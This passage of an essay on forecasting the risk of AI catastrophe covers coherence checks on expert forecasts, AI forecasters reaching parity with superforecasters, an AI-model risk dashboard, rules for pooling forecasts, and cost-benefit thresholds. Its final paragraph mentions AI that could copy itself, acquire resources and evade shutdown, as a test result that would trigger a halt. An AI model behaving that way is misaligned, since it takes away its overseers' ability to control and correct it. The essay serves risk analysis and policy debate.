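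The AI experts' medians were 2% overall and 6% with AGI. One person with both of those forecasts couldn't consistently give AGI by 2070 more than a 33% chance, because a third of 6% already accounts for the entire 2%. An expert who thought AGI by 2070 was likely would have to raise the first number or lower the second. (Group medians can break this rule even if every member obeys it, so the check has to be done person by person.)

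The wording has to match as well. The follow-up question asked about human extinction, without requiring AI to be the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%. AGI made no difference to their forecast if they read the question literally, but it raised the risk more than fourfold if they assumed, as the organisers did, that the question was about AI. Nobody can tell from the published medians how they read it.

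Checks like these can expose careless forecasting, but they can't show which of two careful forecasters is closer to the truth, because a person at 0.12% and a person at 20% can both have perfectly consistent beliefs. The checks are most useful when they find a large mismatch. For example, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a direct estimate five times the product of their separate answers, though the mismatch doesn't show which of the two numbers to change.

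### How the response format changes small probabilities

When the XPT organisers asked the public how likely extinction was by 2100, the median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Because both figures are medians, a few careless answers can't explain the gap. Hardly anyone asked for a percentage would think, unprompted, to write 0.0000067%, which is what the lower answer comes to.

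Averages are even easier to distort when the probabilities are near zero. Suppose 20 people all believe that a risk is 0.1%, but one of them writes 50% to mean "I have no idea". The average rises to 2.6%, and no mistake in the other direction can cancel this out, because nobody can give an answer below zero. The median stays at 0.1%, which is one reason to prefer it for rare events.

Karger and colleagues recognised in 2022 that a tournament on existential risk would need response options fine enough to express very small probabilities. They also proposed using simulated worlds to train people to distinguish between probabilities below 1%.

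Examples can influence experts too. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were exactly 5%. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others didn't want to exceed the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% because they saw it as the most pessimistic respectable answer. A better test would randomly assign panelists to answer in odds or percentages, with or without seeing earlier estimates. If the gap between skeptics and concerned forecasters shrank a lot in one version, part of their disagreement would be about how to use numbers.

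### How AI systems caught up with superforecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of such questions without getting tired, and they have quickly become good at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best AI model. By July 2026 several systems had caught up.

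Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. The company Cassi AI then ranked above them on the market questions too. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

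The test of parity estimates how often luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi's overall score and 14–16% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but this does not prove equal accuracy. A real difference can go undetected in a small sample, and the superforecasters' market score came from only 57 resolved questions.

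Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the conclusions people were drawing from the result. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. They normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, both of which improve accuracy. The comparison also relies on ForecastBench's statistical adjustment for difficulty, which grows less reliable as the superforecasters' answers age. Its earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a panelist's warning that if researchers test enough AI systems, one will eventually pass by chance.

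The company's other main objection is about copying. ForecastBench showed forecasters the current market price, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, followed this up in August by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none were significantly more accurate. This comparison slightly disadvantages the participants, who had seen a price ten days older. But submitting that older price unchanged would still have scored 70.9 on the project's index, while ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1 when shown the price and 51.5 when not shown it.

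The superforecasters had also seen the market price, so copying it doesn't make the comparison unfair to them. Copying still matters because much of the accuracy on those questions came from other people's forecasts, and a question about human extinction has no well-informed market price to start from.

Later results support the claim of parity on ordinary short-range questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict tests, but a year earlier thought that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment cites four quarterly comparisons by Metaculus, in which Metaculus's professional forecasters always beat the bots by a wide margin, but those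 comparisons ended in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models directly about catastrophe. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that the institute updates every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, then gives probabilities with a short explanation. The institute uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

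These are the models' median forecasts from 10 September and the LEAP experts' medians from May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people.

| By | AI-caused: AI models | AI-caused: experts | Any cause: AI models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts differ from the experts' mostly on AI. Subtracting the AI-caused risk from the total leaves about 2.5% for all other causes by 2050 in the models' forecasts and 2.2% in the experts', though subtracting medians is only approximate. The models' forecasts also pass the simplest coherence checks, since the risk from AI is always lower than the risk from all causes and never falls as the deadline gets later.

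The Forecasting Research Institute reports that four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts must add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%. The other three models therefore all gave at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's forecast.

### Are the AI models independent judges?

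Four models that agree are much weaker evidence than four people who reached the same number separately. OpenAI made two of these models and Anthropic made the other two. All four learned from text that included the human debate about AI risk, and they can search for published forecasts before answering. Their median of 12.3% by 2100 almost equals the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. This could be a coincidence, or the models may have largely absorbed the views of people who write about AI risk.

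If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For four forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is 4/3.4, or about 1.2. Nobody knows the real correlation for questions about catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to measure it from.

Agreement between AI systems and a human forecaster can be just as misleading. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely respiratory infections in the United States were to fall by half by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). The similar answers are reassuring about the systems' competence, but the forecasts may not be independent, because one system cited 212 sources, many of which the others could also have read. Nobody will know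 until 2040 whether any of the forecasts was right.

Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing should be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could get a high reciprocal score without being any better at estimating the danger. Researchers could hide published risk estimates from the models' searches and see how far their forecasts move, though this wouldn't remove what the models learned in training.

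The Automated AI Risk Outlook also gets some of its credibility from other systems. Companies such as Cassi matched superforecasters using specialised software built around AI models, while the dashboard uses general models with a simpler set of research tools. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems. More importantly, the records of both kinds of system, like those of the superforecasters, come from questions that closed soon. AI parity with superforecasters on short questions therefore can't settle whether such records are relevant to AI risk.

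### What nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters can do

Alexander talked to researchers at the institute and listed some abilities that still need testing, including conditional forecasting, such as estimating the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected a better measurement within a few months.

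Another difficulty is forecasting what a policy would cause. Forecasters might expect more deaths from COVID-19 if the government requires masks, simply because they think a government is more likely to require masks in a bad outbreak. They could still believe that masks save lives. Nobody can replay history without the policy, so the institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This will show whether AI can tell causes from correlations in a game, which is a start, but the development of AI doesn't have fixed rules as a game does.

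The third is forecasting AI progress, where the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI published its solution to one, Navier–Stokes. Alexander adds that some experts don't think these misses show a special problem with AI questions.

The Automated AI Risk Outlook depends on at least two of these abilities. Its models forecast how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimate the risk of catastrophe at different levels of capability. When each model assumed progress at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42, which would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If the models underestimate AI progress as other forecasters have, their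 headline risk forecasts are probably too low, judging by their own estimates of risk at higher capability. The first check will come on 10 March 2027, for which they predicted a top score of 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

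## How should the conflicting probabilities be used?

A government planning for AI has no reliable way to tell whether the concerned group's 20% or the skeptics' 0.12% is closer to the truth. It could average the two, but the result depends heavily on the averaging method.

### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety used for its AI forecasts, gives 1.7%:

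√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, and 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the two groups is right and the other adds no information, but can't tell which is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on these grounds. A 50% chance that the concerned group is right contributes 10 percentage points by itself, so the average stays at about 10% however low the skeptics' estimate is.

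Taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the strength of the evidence behind each forecast, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains. Extreme forecasts therefore count for much more than in an arithmetic mean. One skeptic in the 2023 project gave a final forecast of one in a million. The arithmetic mean of that forecast and 20% is 10%, but the geometric mean is 0.05%. The lower figure is sensible if the skeptic had very strong evidence, but not if they were careless with small numbers. Some XPT participants gave forecasts of exactly zero, and a single such forecast makes the geometric mean zero.

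The geometric mean gives the same answer whether shared news is taken into account before or after pooling. Suppose evaluators report something that both camps consider three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Tripling each camp's odds and then pooling gives 4.9%, as does tripling the odds of the 1.7% pool. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 21.6% and pooling first gives 25.1%. But that mismatch disappears if the news also changes the camps' weights. The concerned group had thought the news more likely, so its weight should rise from 50% to 58%, and both orders then give 25.1%.

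The geometric mean of the odds has its own inconsistency. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of their odds gives every outcome a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

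On ordinary questions, the geometric mean has been more accurate than the arithmetic mean. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts by about 1,300 people, and the geometric mean clearly beat the arithmetic mean. It also had a better Brier score on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 0.130 against 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved those scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of rule.

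These results provide little evidence about how to combine 20% with 0.12%. When every forecast is between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, and the Metaculus comparison covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%. A relevant test would need many questions on which good forecasters had split between roughly 20% and 0.1%. With 100 such independent questions, about ten events would support the arithmetic mean, and one or two would support the geometric mean.

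### How much weight should each camp get?

Equal weights are natural for someone who considers the two camps equally reliable, but either camp's supporters could argue for something else. The pooled probability changes as follows:

| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15% | 6.2% |
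| 90% | 18% | 13% |

Someone who mostly trusts the skeptics can still end up with a high probability. With the arithmetic mean, a weight of just 4.4% on the concerned group raises the pooled probability to 1%, while the geometric mean requires a weight of 40%. Since short-range accuracy in the XPT didn't predict people's views on long-run risk, forecasting records help little in choosing the weights.

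The median did well on the XPT's early questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses an unweighted median to combine the forecasts of the four AI models in its Automated AI Risk Outlook. But when a group splits into two camps, the median depends on how many people are in each. For all 22 final forecasts in the 2023 project, it would be 2.2%, halfway between the most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%. It falls in that gap because the organisers recruited eleven people for each side. With a few more skeptics, it would have been one of the skeptics' own forecasts.

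### When to push the average further

The right probability is sometimes more extreme than any of the forecasts. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a coin has an unknown bias, like Aumann's. Two experts each see it land heads once, and each gives a 2/3 probability of heads on the next toss. That is right if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the right probability is 3/4.

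Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast towards 0% or 100% to allow for this, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. It can also correct for random mistakes near 0% or 100%, which tend to pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, such mistakes don't pull the median or, arguably, an average of log odds towards 50%.

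Extremizing the 1.7% pool with a power of 2.5, a common rule of thumb, would produce 0.004%, a thirtieth of the skeptics' own forecast. This odd result occurs because the formula pushes the pool away from 50%, as if everyone had started there. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the adjustment should depend on the prior, and that the best combined forecast is sometimes less extreme than the average. Pushing the pool away from the prior with the same power raises it to 3.7% if the prior for an AI catastrophe is 1%, and lowers it to 0.33% if the prior is 5%.

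So extremizing the two camps' forecasts requires first settling the prior, which is a large part of what the camps disagree about. We also have little reason to extremize, because the participants had shared most of their evidence by the end of eight weeks. Even on ordinary questions, the benefit is uncertain. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the recency-weighted geometric mean, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that choosing the power gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom, and a power that fits old questions may not suit new ones.

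### The case against using the numbers

All these methods assume that the forecasts contain useful information. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the forecasts contain too little to guide governments. They accept that people can, in principle, give probabilities for unique events. But they think that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that nobody can explain why the risk from AI is one number rather than another.

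No past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to provide a reference class. A good theory could make up for the missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

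Forecasters' records are hard to use here, because it takes many forecasts to show who is better at estimating small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. The numbers are this large partly because the two forecasters in their example answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 would be enough with the Brier score, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Even 800 is far more than the number of extinction risks anyone could score.

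Narayanan and Kapoor also think many estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They don't examine why estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI. That is a sensible principle for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

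A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The reader argued that the policies should also work well if the risk is high.

Forecasters have replied that a government that leaves out the numbers is still guessing, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and people interpret such words very differently. People also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15%. Forecasters also value seeing how an estimate changes. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021,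 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting unusual events, but the Ukraine forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes the more practical objection that even an accurate probability may not help anyone decide what to do. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think enough about what kinds of machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of that demand could have missed laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 20% still wouldn't know what to prevent.

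Narayanan and Kapoor have since said more about what they would do instead. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. They plan to test regularly whether it can automate AI research, partly to get early warning of its effects. They also want a broad set of defences, including much more effort to make society resilient. Governments could do most of this without agreeing on a probability of extinction, although they would still have to decide how much to spend.

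### Belief and Plausibility

Another proposal is to ask each forecaster for more than one number. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3.

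Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief", which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 "Plausibility", which is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that allows for ignorance. A forecaster divides a total of 1 between evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I):

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

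probability = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same probability can stand for very different states of knowledge. Lohn works through what the concerned group might have meant by its starting forecast of 25%:

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

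Someone who gives the first answer knows the odds and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while someone who gives the second knows almost nothing and can't rule one out. People may also say "25% probability" when they mean 25% Belief with no evidence against a catastrophe, written as [0.25, 0, 0.75].

The two camps could even have the same Belief. If the skeptics' answer were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, as they were at the start of the project. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against a catastrophe is. Lohn doesn't think the forecasters meant this, since their arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for one. Nobody asked them, though two extra questions would have been enough to find out.

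The main difficulty comes when someone has to act, because weighing costs against benefits requires deciding how much of the ignorance to count as risk. A government that acted on a Plausibility of 99.7% would accept almost any precaution, while one that acted on a Belief of 0.1% would accept very few. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out and gives 25% for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, another common choice, gives 49.9%. Lohn's formula is also sensitive to small changes when there is so little evidence, because raising the evidence for a catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.003 would double the probability to 50%.

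Combining forecasts is no easier with Belief and Plausibility than with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the two camps had independent evidence, and their final forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, are treated as evidence for a catastrophe. If the rest of each forecast is ignorance, their combined Belief is 20.1% and their Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule, the standard method, gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 0.03%, lower than either camp's forecast. Yager's rule, which counts conflicting evidence as ignorance, gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20.1%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and suggests a version of geometric pooling for experts who have read the same evidence.

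These forecasts are also hard to score. We can reasonably expect between 20% and 70% of events with a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 70% to happen. But someone who always gives a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100% can never fail that test. A penalty for wide ranges would discourage this, but it would also reward people for claiming to know more than they do, and somebody would have to choose its size.

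Lohn's questions are probably more useful for planning research than for replacing probabilities. If a forecaster's 25% mostly reflects ignorance, it may be worth funding more research before making an expensive decision. If it reflects good evidence on both sides, waiting for more research is less likely to help.

### When does the disagreement change the decision?

Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The two camps' median forecasts for a disaster of that size were 1% and 32%, so on this view their disagreement didn't matter for policy.

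Whether that is right depends on what the policy costs. A precaution is worthwhile if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost, which happens when the risk is above a threshold:

threshold = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss from a catastrophe)

Suppose an existential catastrophe would cost $10,000 trillion, or roughly a century of the world's output at its 2022 level. One possible precaution is a program to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, which costs $0.1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk. Another is a long international halt to the development of more capable AI, which costs $50 trillion in lost growth and removes half of the risk. (All these numbers are invented.)

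| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | Expected saving if the risk is 0.12% | Expected saving if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $0.1 trillion | 0.01% | $1.2 trillion | $200 trillion |
| Halt | $50 trillion | 1% | $6 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

Both camps should support testing. Even at a probability of 0.12%, it saves twelve times what it costs, so a government doesn't need to know which camp is right. They should disagree about the halt, which is well worth its cost by the concerned group's estimate but wastes $44 trillion by the skeptics'. With equal weights, the two pooling rules give probabilities of 1.7% and 10%, both high enough to justify the halt. If the halt cost $250 trillion, the threshold would be 5%, and the decision would depend on which pooling rule was used.

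The other numbers in the formula are just as open to dispute. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, it could easily be a thousand times larger. The threshold would then fall to 0.001%, and the skeptics should support a halt too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. With a large enough loss, almost any forecast above zero justifies almost any precaution, so the forecast no longer affects the decision.

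Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to make a catastrophe more likely. If they are right, a halt would increase the risk, and no forecast, however high, would justify it. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to halt development.

The formula also needs the risk without the precaution, which forecasters don't usually give. James, the skeptic, gave a low forecast partly because safety researchers were so worried, and he was counting on their work. A government that cut funding for safety research because of his forecast would remove one of the reasons the forecast was low. Governments need forecasts with and without each policy, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published some preliminary ones from AI models.

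A policy can also depend on future evidence. The median skeptic in 2023 would have raised their forecast to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In this example, the halt becomes worthwhile at 1%. The two camps could agree in advance to halt if testing found those abilities, even though the concerned group would rather halt now.
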